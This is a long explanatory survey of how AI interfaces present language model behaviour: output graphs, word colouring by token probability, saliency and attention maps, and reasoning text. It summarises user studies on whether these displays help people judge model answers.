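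Players did not become suspicious of every request. Among people who gave money, players gave more to the charity than the video group did (an average of $72, compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43, compared with $61), though these differences may be due to chance. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, so lower trust is unlikely to explain the result. The game also contained examples of manipulation and emotional appeals, and these warnings may have produced the result, rather than any understanding of how post-training works.

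The model in the browser cannot search the web, run a program or use a calculator. A user who has learned about language models only from this demonstration has no reason to ask whether a chatbot's mistake came from the model or from a web page it retrieved.

Cho and colleagues chose GPT-2 for their tool because people recognise it, it runs quickly and its architecture resembles that of later models. That resemblance makes it suitable for teaching the sequence of steps, but GPT-2 is less capable than current models. GPT-2 Small soon drifts off topic, and a visitor may blame next-word prediction itself, although current chatbots also write one token at a time and can stay on topic for pages. Georgia Tech presents the tool as showing how ChatGPT and Claude process language, which makes that mistake more likely. Participants asked to see larger models, but these are too big to run in a browser,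 and long inputs would crowd the display.

### Showing many whole outputs at once

A next-token chart also covers only one step, and uncertainty at one step can differ greatly from uncertainty about the answer. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked a model to name a Greek god or goddess. At temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9, it kept answering Zeus and varied only the phrasing. A chart of the first word might have shown several strong candidates because a reply can begin in several ways, even though the answer was hardly in doubt.

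Ordinary chatbots hide this kind of pattern by printing one reply. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed participants one response or ten, with and without highlighting of what the ten had in common, then asked them about trust and human-likeness. According to Reif and colleagues' summary, a single response encourages undue trust and makes the model seem more human, while several responses help people understand that its output is probabilistic.

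Ten replies are a lot to read, and a hundred are too many. Reif and colleagues interviewed 13 researchers who work with language models, and found that many sampled five to ten outputs to "get a feel" for a prompt but had no agreed way of describing how varied the results were. One wondered whether stories with different plots count as similar if they are all about a boy named Joe and a dog named Fido. The team then built GROVE, which draws many outputs as branching paths:

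1. The software splits each output into words, or into phrases or sentences if the user prefers.
2. It turns each word into a point and links it to the word that follows.
3. It merges points from different outputs when the words are similar enough in meaning and position. The user can adjust how similar they must be.
4. It joins any run of words without a branch into a single point.

In GROVE, points grow with the number of outputs that contain them, so repetition stands out. In one set of invented historical figures, most were named Elara. Where outputs share a point, a reader could follow the start of one into the end of another and read a sentence that the model never wrote, so GROVE draws each output as its own continuous line.

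These lines show how often an output appeared in a sample, whereas Transformer Explainer shows the probabilities the model computed. A sample can miss unlikely outputs. For example, an output with a 1% chance of appearing will be absent from about 82% of samples of 20.

Reif and colleagues compared the graph with a plain scrolling list in three online studies. Participants, acting as game designers, used both displays to examine descriptions of fantasy monsters and places.

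| Task | Participants (analysed) | More accurate display | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which of two sets of outputs is more diverse | 47 (36) | Graph | 12 points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from one prompt | 44 (26) | List | 6 points |
| Answer questions about 20 outputs from each of two prompts | 40 (40) | List | 10 points |

All three differences were statistically significant. The analysed samples in the first two studies are smaller because they exclude people who ran out of time on one of the displays, including 18 of 44 participants in the second. The list worked best for details such as how often a name or phrase appeared.

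The graph's one advantage depends on a questionable standard for correct answers. The two sets in each comparison came from the same prompt at temperatures 0.1 apart, and the researchers counted the set with the higher temperature as more diverse. With softmax, a higher temperature spreads the probabilities for any one token more evenly, but when both sets are small, the one with the higher temperature can still be less diverse by chance. The Zeus answers also show that a higher temperature can leave the content unchanged.

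Participants' impressions again did not reliably match their performance. When they rated each display separately, they did not report understanding the diversity of the outputs better with the graph, even in the study where it made them more accurate. Asked to choose between the graph and the list, they favoured the graph for this purpose in all three studies, including the two where they gave more correct answers with the list. About 80% of comments on combining the displays were positive, but the studies did not test a combined version.

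None of the three studies asked participants what they thought a language model was. One participant, however, praised the graph as a "bird's-eye view of the AI's 'brain'", although each line in it is a finished piece of text and the software has no access to the model's internals.

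## Word colouring that shows how probable each word was

Software can save the probability of each token a model produces and colour each word of the answer accordingly. When improbable words are shown in red, readers can easily take them for mistakes, because the text looks like a page marked by a teacher.

Some developers encourage a similar reading. *LLMbench* (2026) presents a tool for comparing two models' answers side by side, and describes clusters of red as "passages of sustained uncertainty". In *LLM-FACETS*, Lucas, Buscemi and colleagues (2026) describe an auditing tool with five colours, from dark green for tokens with a probability of at least 0.8 to red for those below 0.2. They designed it partly for compliance officers who do not program, and write that such auditors can immediately see when a model is "guessing", though whether they can depends on what the colours measure.

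### From token probabilities to a colour

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, set out a typical calculation. The software takes the probability of each token that the model produced and converts it to a logarithm. It ignores punctuation, averages the logarithms of the tokens that make up each word, and turns the average into an uncertainty score:

u = 1 − exp((ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

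Here n is the number of tokens in the word, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Suppose the word "uncertainty" consists of the tokens "un", "certain" and "ty", with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. Their natural logarithms are −0.105, −0.693 and −0.223, which average −0.341. The exponential of −0.341 is 0.71, so the word's uncertainty is about 0.29. The display gives the word a fairly light red background, and words with higher uncertainty get a darker one.

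This score also differs from the chance that the model would have written something else, which is roughly 64% here because the three probabilities multiply to 0.36. Averaging stops long words from looking doubtful merely because they have more tokens, but it can also hide an improbable token. If the first token of an unusual surname had a probability of 0.05 and the other two had 0.99 each, the surname would score 0.63, while a single-token surname with a probability of 0.05 would score 0.95.

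The designer also has to decide which colour to give each range of scores. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, coloured tokens pink and labelled them "slightly uncertain" when their probability fell below about 0.61, and used a stronger red below about 0.37. A token with a probability of 0.6 would therefore be pink in their display but light green, for "high" confidence, in Lucas and colleagues' tool.

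### Why probability is not truth

The calculation uses only the probabilities of tokens, and a true statement can contain improbable ones. A model asked when the Second World War ended in Europe might begin its answer with "It", "The", "In" or "World". If each had a probability of 0.25, the first word would score 0.75 and appear dark red, although all four could begin an answer that correctly gives 1945.

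A false statement can just as easily contain probable words. After "The Great Wall of China is visible from", "space" is very likely, because people usually finish the sentence that way, whether they are repeating the myth or mocking it. A model could predict the next word in such texts extremely well and still give a high probability to a falsehood.

Each probability also depends on the words before it. If the software happens to choose "butler" in the detective story, at 14%, that word turns red. But the model then computes all later probabilities from a text in which the butler did it, so a long passage about the butler's motive may have almost no colour. At best, the red shows where the story first went wrong, but not how much of the later text is wrong.

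Experiments have found many such confident errors. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) tested three fairly small models on trivia questions. They identified questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then changed the prompt so that it got some of them wrong. Between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports the same kind of error, and also that many correct answers came with lower certainty. In an example from *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (2025), misleading text in the prompt led a model to give a wrong answer with higher scores, while a neutral prompt produced a hedged answer with more evenly spread scores.

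Low probability is still some evidence of error. Simhi and colleagues cite studies in which models made fewer false statements when they declined to answer at low certainty. A low probability is most informative when the alternatives to a word are rival answers, as with a date or a measurement, but it is little evidence of whether the claim is true when they are synonyms.

### An early test with programmers

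The same code can be written in many equally good ways, since a programmer can give a variable almost any name. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, knew of no earlier experiment on whether highlighting improbable tokens helped programmers, although OpenAI's website for developers already offered such highlighting. They asked 30 programmers at a large technology company to correct three short programs written by Codex, an OpenAI model. Each participant worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on improbable tokens, and one with highlights on tokens that programmers were likely to change.

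To find those tokens, the researchers asked nine other programmers to correct the same programs, with six working on each. The researchers highlighted any token that at least four of the six had changed. They set the cut-off for improbable tokens at 0.694 so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

Participants took 8.6 minutes per program with likely edits highlighted, clearly less than the 9.6 minutes they took with improbable tokens highlighted. Without highlights they took 9.3 minutes. Their programs passed 50% of the tests with likely edits highlighted, 30% with improbable tokens highlighted and 38% with no highlights, but these differences could be due to chance.

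The improbable tokens included correct keywords such as "class" and "return", while a wrongly named function got no highlight. Participants largely ignored the highlights on improbable tokens, leaving 74% of those tokens unchanged, compared with 77% when the same tokens had no highlight. Highlighting the tokens likely to be edited reduced the share left unchanged from 54% to 35%. One participant said there were so many highlights on improbable tokens that they became "noise".

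The comparison favoured the likely edits, because other people had already corrected the same programs. A tool for new code would not have those corrections, though Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from records of programmers' past edits. The ten-minute limit on each program also made the results less clear, since 70% of attempts reached it in each of the other two conditions. The experiment shows that highlights can help when they mark likely errors, but highlights based on the model's own probabilities did not do that here.

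### Does colouring make people more careful?

Villavicencio and colleagues tested word colouring on medical questions. They recruited 192 American participants online. Nearly all had degrees, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no questions with the help of prepared answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. Half of the prepared answers were wrong. Participants could also follow links or search the web.

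The researchers assigned 48 people at random to each of four displays. One showed no uncertainty, and another coloured each word using the calculation above. A third used a bar to show one uncertainty score for the whole answer. The last divided the answer into a central claim and arguments for and against it, each with its own score.

| Display | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | Correct answers |
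|---|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 51.7% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| Each word coloured | 73.0% | 57.3% | 4.16 | 64.8% |
| Score for each argument | 66.9% | 51.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| One score for the answer | 65.7% | 55.1% | 4.09 | 61.7% |

Word colouring made people more likely to agree with the AI (odds ratio 1.62). Agreement rose by about six percentage points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. On yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, these changes cancelled out, so accuracy barely changed. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant.

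The two coarser displays did not change agreement significantly, but they lowered people's confidence in their own answers, by 0.23 standard deviations for the single score and 0.40 for the scored arguments. This may have been an improvement, since participants without any display rated their confidence above 4 out of 5 while getting a third of the answers wrong. But people also checked less when they saw the scored arguments. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%.

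Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that marking doubtful words could make people agree more because the colours provide "local reassurance". *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring the uncertainty of individual passages, warns of a similar effect, where readers who see highlights on part of an answer may assume that someone has checked the rest. The experiment did not test either explanation. Some participants described the colours as a guide to what needed checking, while others found them distracting.

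The rise in agreement needs to be replicated because it only just reached statistical significance in a study that compared three displays with the baseline on about ten measures. The displays also differed in more than their level of detail. The word scores came from token probabilities, while the other two displays used scores that the model wrote when asked how uncertain it was. The researchers chose methods that are common at each level, which makes the results relevant to real products, but the study can't show that finer detail caused the difference.

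### A display that made people follow advice less

Bo and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction. They recruited 400 Americans online and gave them logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. Participants answered each question alone, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model. The researchers varied whether the advice was good or bad.

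One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with improbable words in pink or red, and a third saw it with a sentence reminding them to verify the information. A fourth group saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. The ratio is how often people followed right advice divided by how often they followed wrong advice, so higher is better.

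| Advice | Followed it when right | Rejected it when wrong | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With coloured words | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

Colouring helped people reject wrong advice about as much as withholding the answer did. People with coloured words also seemed to follow right advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. Bo and colleagues conclude that colouring had the least effect on reliance of the three interventions, which is true of the ratio. Only the one-sentence disclaimer improved the ratio significantly, and only on the logic questions. On the bean-counting task, colouring made people less likely to adopt good advice in full (30%, compared with 47%).

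Colouring also affected confidence in an unhelpful way. On the logic questions, people who saw coloured words gained more confidence after wrongly following or rejecting the advice than after deciding correctly. They rated the advice as less accurate, less helpful and less reassuring than the plain-advice group did. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants that the colours came from token probabilities, but they included a reminder of which colours meant "uncertain" on every page with advice.

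Differences between the experiments could explain why colouring increased agreement in one and reduced it in the other. In the study by Bo and colleagues, people had already chosen an answer, so a red word gave them a reason to keep it. The participants who answered medical questions had no earlier answer to return to and probably knew less about the subject. In both experiments, colouring changed how much people agreed with the AI but didn't reliably make them better at telling when it was right.

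### When marking doubtful text helps

The most favourable result comes from *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023). Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) published a later version of the study as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*. In the second experiment of the 2023 paper, 120 Americans used a search tool built on GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. The tool coloured only the measurements, showing them in red if their token had a probability of 50% or less. One group also saw the more probable measurements in green.

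For the last pair of cars, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong measurement. Of the people who saw no colours, 26% chose the right car, compared with 53% of those who saw red figures and 58% of those who saw red and green. The colours worked by prompting people to ask again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw colours asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 2 of the 19 who didn't.

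This display avoided the problem of synonyms, because a car's cargo space has one correct value and any other figure is a different answer. To make the colours informative, the researchers gave the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one about the last pair, so errors tended to be red and a second query tended to correct them. The experiment shows that people will act on a good warning, but it does not show what they would do if a wrong figure were green.

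A system can also adjust its scores to track factual support more closely. For *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical model on 7,059 pieces of text, from single words to long passages, which a language model with web search had labelled as supported or unsupported. The statistical model used signals from the generation of the text to estimate how likely each piece was to be supported. U-Lens then lists the most doubtful parts of an answer, describes what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as searching the web or asking another model.

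Eighteen participants each checked one long answer with U-Lens and another with a simpler display that labelled each sentence as having low, medium or high support. They had five checks per answer. With U-Lens they finished in 22 minutes on average, compared with 29, and used an average of 0.13 checks on text without errors, compared with 1.75. They also wrote better notes for a colleague who would use the answer. They were right about whether the text was correct 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the simpler display, but this difference was not statistically significant.

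Both displays used the same adjusted scores, so the improvement must have come from what U-Lens added, such as more precise targets, a ranking, and advice on what to check. Mei and colleagues did not compare U-Lens with raw word colouring or plain text. The same language model, GPT-5.4, labelled the training examples and helped identify the errors in the test answers, which may have made U-Lens look better at finding errors than it is.

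Together, the experiments favour a more selective display than a heatmap of every word. It would mark only names, numbers and claims that a reader can check, score them by how often similar claims turn out to be wrong, and tell the reader what is in doubt and where to look. Vasconcelos and colleagues' participants asked for this kind of help even with the better highlights, because a highlight alone did not tell them whether to delete the code, add to it or rewrite the whole line.

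However, better marking could make the unmarked text more dangerous. Some U-Lens users said they read it less carefully, and one said of an unmarked sentence containing an error, "there is no way I would verify that sentence". *SpanUQ* recommends telling users that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness, and avoiding designs that make unmarked text look verified. Such warnings should be tested on errors to which the model assigned high probability, because the colours do not flag them.

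## Saliency and attention maps over text

A saliency map colours parts of the input using a score for their influence on the output, whereas a probability display colours words in the model's answer. For the detective story, a saliency map might show "muddy boots" in dark red when the model names the gardener. Researchers calculate influence in several ways, which can rank different words highest, so the map may not provide the evidence the two viewers lacked, even though it seems to show which clue the model used.

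### Five ways to score a word

Suppose the story includes the sentence "They found mud, soil and gloves", and S is the model's score for "gardener" as the next word. In *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), which compares several methods on six models, the quantity to explain is likewise the model's preference for a particular token. Now imagine a tiny model in which either "mud" or "soil" adds 2 to the score, both together add no more than one, and "gloves" adds 0.5:

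S = 2(m + s − ms) + 0.5g

Here m, s and g are each 1 if the corresponding word is present and 0 if it is missing. With all three present, S is 2.5.

**Removing a word.** The simplest score is the drop in S when one word disappears:

aᵢ = S(all words) − S(all words except i)

Removing "mud" leaves S at 2.5 because "soil" has the same effect, so both words score 0. Removing "gloves" lowers S to 2, so "gloves" scores 0.5.

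**Gradient times input.** The gradient measures how quickly S changes when a word's number xᵢ changes very slightly. The software multiplies it by the number itself:

aᵢ = xᵢ × ∂S/∂xᵢ

The gradient for "mud" is 2(1 − s), which is 0 when "soil" is present. In a real model, the software repeats the multiplication for every number in the list that represents a token and combines the results.

**Integrated gradients.** This method starts from a baseline x̄ that represents missing information, here all zeros. It averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the real input:

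aᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

Along this path the gradient for "mud" falls steadily from 2 to 0, so its average is 1.

**Shapley values.** These come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. The software adds the words in every possible order and averages the increase in S when word i arrives:

φᵢ = average over all orders of [S(earlier words and i) − S(earlier words)]

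"Mud" adds 2 if it comes before "soil" and nothing if it comes after, so its score is the average, 1. Twenty words can be ordered in more than two quintillion ways, so the popular tool SHAP approximates the values.

The four methods give these scores:

| Method | "mud" | "soil" | "gloves" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a word | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
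| Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The first two maps would colour only "gloves", while the other two would give "gloves" the palest colour. All four calculations are correct. Removal measures the effect of deleting one word and keeping the rest, whereas Shapley values share the credit between words that can replace each other.

**Attention weights.** An attention map colours each word by how strongly the model draws on it at some point in the calculation:

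λᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

This is softmax again, applied to the match between the current token's query q and each key kᵢ, where d is the number of entries in each. The formula for S does not determine these weights, because two models could compute the same S with different attention. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large effect, since the model multiplies it by the word's value. If "gloves" has a weight of 0.6 and a value of 0.1, it contributes 0.06, while "mud", with a weight of 0.2 and a value of 1, contributes 0.2. "Mud" therefore has the larger effect, even though the map shows it in a paler colour.

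Larger models create more disagreements. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a gradient can be zero even when a bigger change to the word would alter the output. Removing words can leave broken sentences of a kind that is rare in the model's training data, so a method called ReAGent replaces each word with plausible alternatives instead.

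### Unfaithful maps and misread maps

A map is unfaithful if it does not match what the model computed. A faithful map can still mislead if the viewer draws the wrong conclusion from it. The integrated-gradients map in the example correctly gives "mud" a high score. But a viewer who concludes that the model would not have favoured the gardener without "mud" is mistaken, because removing the word changes nothing. A better calculation can fix an unfaithful map, but it would not correct this viewer's mistake.

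### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers debated whether attention maps faithfully explain a model's output well before ChatGPT. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied an older kind of network that reads a text in both directions, then classifies it or answers a question about it. When one network correctly classified a film review as negative, its attention fell mostly on "waste", from "what a waste of time". Jain and Wallace then constructed different weights that put the attention on "was". The output was still 0.01, on a scale where 0 is negative and 1 is positive. They argued that the two words could not both be responsible for the same output, so highlighting either one was misleading.

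They also measured how closely attention agreed with other measures of importance, using a rank correlation where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. For film reviews, the average correlation with a gradient-based score was only 0.37. It was about 0.65 in a much simpler network, which processed each word separately before averaging. The first network's correlation was probably lower because its information at each position includes some from the surrounding words, so attention to a word such as "waste" is partly attention to its neighbours.

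Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the evidence from weak correlations convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that computes them and searched for a new set for each review separately. An average review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights would be expected to give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that attention offers only one possible explanation, so finding a second does not refute it.

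Their own experiments partly supported attention as an explanation. On two news-sorting tasks, a network with equal weights on every word did almost as well as one with learned attention (0.960 against 0.964 on one of them, where 1 is perfect). They concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it", and dropped those tasks. They then gave the learned weights to a simpler model that looked at each word on its own. On film reviews, this model scored 0.905 with the learned weights, 0.863 with equal weights, and 0.700 with weights from a network trained to attend differently. On one medical task, however, the weights from the differently trained network worked as well as the originals.

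Learned attention therefore carries some information about which words are useful for a task, but this does not show that a particular network reached its verdict because of the word "waste". In *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, Akula and Zhu (2022) ran experiments with people to test whether attention maps increase trust and reliance on tasks where attention agrees with other measures. They concluded that attention still cannot serve as an explanation. Trust is a doubtful standard, though, because a good explanation of a bad model should reduce people's trust in that model.

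### Maps of a model that has learned nothing

A simple way to check any map is to break the model and see whether the map changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. In another, they trained a model on shuffled labels, so that it memorised its examples but could only guess on new ones.

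Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the weights became random, so they could not have been showing what the model had learned. For a picture of a bird, integrated gradients and gradient times input still showed the bird's outline after many layers had become random, even though the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. Both methods multiply by the input, so the structure of the picture appears in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues found that a simple edge detector, which uses no trained model, produced images much like some of the maps.

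*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results of these tests depend on the data and the task. In its experiments, guided backpropagation passed when the pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label. Passing also doesn't prove that a map is correct, because researchers usually don't know what the correct map would look like.

The warning about judging maps by eye also applies to text. Readers know that "waste" suggests a negative film review, so a map that highlights it looks right whether or not the model used the word.

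### Faithfulness in generative models

One map can cover a film-review classifier's single decision, but a chatbot makes a new prediction for every token, so a 200-token reply needs 200 maps or some summary of them. The map for "gardener" at the end of a long reply might mainly highlight the model's earlier remark about the gardener, and barely highlight the boots.

Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. One common test blanks out words at random, keeping each with a probability equal to its score, and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found that a map can do better on this test just by highlighting more of the text, since a map with an average score of 0.6 keeps twice as many words as one with an average of 0.3. They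 rescaled the maps so that each kept the same expected share of words, then compared methods on two fairly small models, Llama and Mistral. Their own new method did well when the test removed the highlighted words, but no method was consistently best when the test kept those words and removed others.

Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 passages, each with a story excerpt followed by a science excerpt and a question that only the science excerpt answers. In their example, the story is about a woman returning to her village after a storm, and the question asks where in a plant photosynthesis mainly happens, so a good map should highlight the science. Integrated gradients and a method that combines attention across layers scored below zero on all four language models, meaning they put more weight on the irrelevant story than on the key words. The team's own method, HETA, scored between 4.25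 and 5.10.

There are reasons to be cautious about those numbers. By the published definition, a map's scores add up to 1 and HETA's scores are never negative, so HETA's result should not exceed 1. The test also works only if the model relied on the science text. If the story had distracted the model, a faithful map would highlight the story and score badly. Two other language models chose the key words, so the benchmark measures agreement with their choice of relevant evidence rather than faithfulness.

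As of 2026, there is no accepted standard method for showing which words a generative model used. Even a perfect map would leave out what the model did with those words, which reasoning text and diagrams of a model's internals are supposed to show.

### How viewers misread the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, coloured words at random to study how people misread saliency maps separately from whether the maps are faithful to the model. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short sentences each from reviews. The participants believed the colours explained how an AI had judged whether each review was positive. They rated from 1 to 7 how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, producing 7,500 ratings.

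Colour had by far the strongest effect, so people used the map. But among words of the same colour, ratings rose with length up to about eight letters and then fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rose because longer words have larger coloured boxes. People also rated emotionally loaded words higher and words in longer sentences lower. Their ratings drifted upwards during the study.

The team repeated the study twice, first with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking system, then with 60 new participants and real integrated-gradients scores from a sentiment classifier. The table shows which factors had a statistically significant effect in each study.

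| Factor | Reviews, random colours | German fact-checking, random colours | Reviews, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Place in the series of sentences | Yes | Yes | No |
| Colour rank within the sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emotional strength of the word | Yes | Not tested | No |
| How common the word is | No | No | Yes |
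| Capital letters, position or grammatical role | No | Yes | No |

Apart from colour, only word length had an effect in all three studies.

Participants' comments suggest that they mixed what the map showed with their own opinions. One gave a red full stop only 3 out of 7, unsure why a full stop would be important. This may have been sensible scepticism, since random colours produce many maps that make no sense. But the same scepticism could lead an auditor to miss a real fault in a model that did depend on full stops. Another participant saw almost no colour on a surname and wrote that the AI "probably didn't even notice the last name". A pale colour only means that the word scored low on one measure, and the model may still have used it.

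Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. For *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) recruited 100 people to rate the importance of words in Wikipedia sentences, again for a supposed fact-checking system. When the colours were random, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because the two words form a phrase. A word seemed less important next to an unrelated word that was more strongly coloured. When the colours showed real SHAP scores, neighbours still influenced the ratings, but within phrases the influence came from the word on the right, so its direction is uncertain. The study also reproduced the effect of word length.

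Language models split some words into several tokens, which would probably make these maps harder for viewers to interpret. If the software colours the two pieces of a split word differently, the viewer has to combine the colours without knowing how.

Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in their third study. The first placed a bar above each word, with the same width for every word and fixed upper and lower limits. This removed the effect of word length, but not most of the other effects. The second adjusted the colours to cancel the errors that a statistical model predicted. This stopped the drift over time, but word length then caused a different distortion. Bars are therefore a reasonable choice for a short sentence, but they do not stop people from relying on their own opinions instead of what the bars show.

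### Conclusions the display cannot support

In the credit card interviews by Xuan and colleagues, one chart showed how much each of six financial figures contributed to an applicant's score, calculated with SHAP. All nine participants read the contributions correctly. But four used them to infer how the score would change if a figure rose, and one reasoned that figures with negative contributions must be too low and should increase. The chart doesn't contain that information, just as a high score for "mud" doesn't show what would happen if the word were removed.

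A second chart used curves to show how the predicted score would change if one figure varied while the others stayed fixed. All nine participants took the steepness or shape of a curve as a measure of that figure's importance to the current score. When they later saw all the charts together, some used one chart to confirm what they had wrongly inferred from another.

In the online study, 316 participants saw either the contributions or the curves. One group had only the chart and a short note. A second could also ask a chatbot questions, and it told them when a question could not be answered from the chart and why. A third had a fuller version of the chatbot that also gave them a suitable explanation. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. Six could not be answered from the chart, so the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table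 shows how often participants chose it.

| Help before the test | Contributions chart | Curves |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and short note | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Chatbot that also gave a suitable explanation | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Participants who used the full version of the chatbot also did better on questions that the chart *could* answer (80.4%, compared with 67.6%, for the contributions chart), so they hadn't just learned to choose "cannot tell" more often. Practice could explain some of their advantage over the chart-only group, which spent about ten minutes on the study instead of sixteen, but not their advantage over the group with the limited version, which took almost the same time as they did. The test came immediately after the training, and people with the most help still drew unsupported conclusions on more than a third of the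 relevant questions.

### When an explanation feels clearer

Another approach is to put a written explanation beside the display. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, write one for each of seven displays, including a SHAP chart and coloured words. They recruited 128 people online, who rated every display with and without the text. With the text, average ratings on 5-point scales rose from 3.61 to 3.96 for understanding how the model being explained works, and from 3.76 to 4.01 for trust in its prediction. An earlier study with 63 people and text by GPT-4o found similar increases.

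Neither study tested whether participants could interpret the display, predict the model's behaviour or spot an error. Participants only gave one rating for their own understanding and one for trust. Truss and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have helped people understand, or created an illusion of understanding by sounding logical. They found a statistical link between the rise in trust and the rise in perceived understanding, which is consistent with both possibilities.

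GPT-5.6 Sol also had instructions to end each text with how the display helps real users and to include any available improvements in accuracy. The text beside a heatmap of a circuit board said that such maps had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93%. This could reasonably lead a reader to trust the system more without understanding the heatmap any better.

The display that used coloured words to explain how a classifier predicted someone's job from a short biography had the highest average rating for understanding, 4.26 out of 5. It also gained the least from the written explanation. People evidently find coloured text easy to understand, but Schuff and colleagues' participants misread this format. People who find a display easy have little reason to ask for help or look for its limits.

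### How far the findings apply to chatbots

None of these four experiments on how people interpret displays used a map of a chatbot's reply. Schuff and colleagues and Jacovi and colleagues presented their coloured sentences as coming from classifiers. Xuan and colleagues used tabular data, as did five of the seven displays in the study by Truss and colleagues.

The effects of word length and neighbouring words probably carry over to chatbots, because they appeared even with random colours and so depend on how people look at coloured text rather than on the system behind it. Their size may differ, since Schuff and colleagues left out unusually long sentences and most of the rest had no more than about a dozen words, whereas a chatbot prompt can run to several pages. People could be more likely to substitute their own opinion when the system is a chatbot, since many already think of chatbots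 as intelligent.

With text, people seem just as likely to mistake a contribution for a prediction of what would happen otherwise, but the remedy is harder to apply. Xuan and colleagues wrote down in advance what each chart could and could not establish, and when a chart was not enough, their guide could run a reliable calculation on a small model. For a large language model, the guide would often have no well-tested explanation to offer instead.

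Unlike people who receive a credit decision, chatbot users can edit the prompt and try again. Researchers could use this to directly test whether people understand a saliency map. They could show people a prompt coloured by saliency, ask which word would change the answer if deleted, and then run the prompt several times without that word, since random sampling can also change the reply.

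## Reasoning text shown to users

Reasoning text is the text a model writes before its answer. For the detective story, it might read: "The boots were muddy. Only the gardener had been outside. Wait, what about the butler?" This text is evidence that the model followed the clue only to the extent that it faithfully reflects the process that produced "gardener", but a viewer who already thinks the model followed the clue may take it as proof.

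### What appears on the screen

Products differ in how much of a model's reasoning text they show. DeepSeek R1 shows all of it, often pages for a simple problem. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic withhold the original text for commercial reasons, though they charge for it. Their users see a summary instead. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, add that a smaller model may write the summary, and that some products show only labels such as "planning" or "evaluating".

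| Display | Source of the words | What the reader cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning text | The model, before its answer | Whether the answer depended on these words |
| Summary | Often another model | What the summary left out or tidied up |
| Status label | The product | Almost everything |
| Explanation inside the answer | The model, as part of its reply | Whether the stated reasons played any part |

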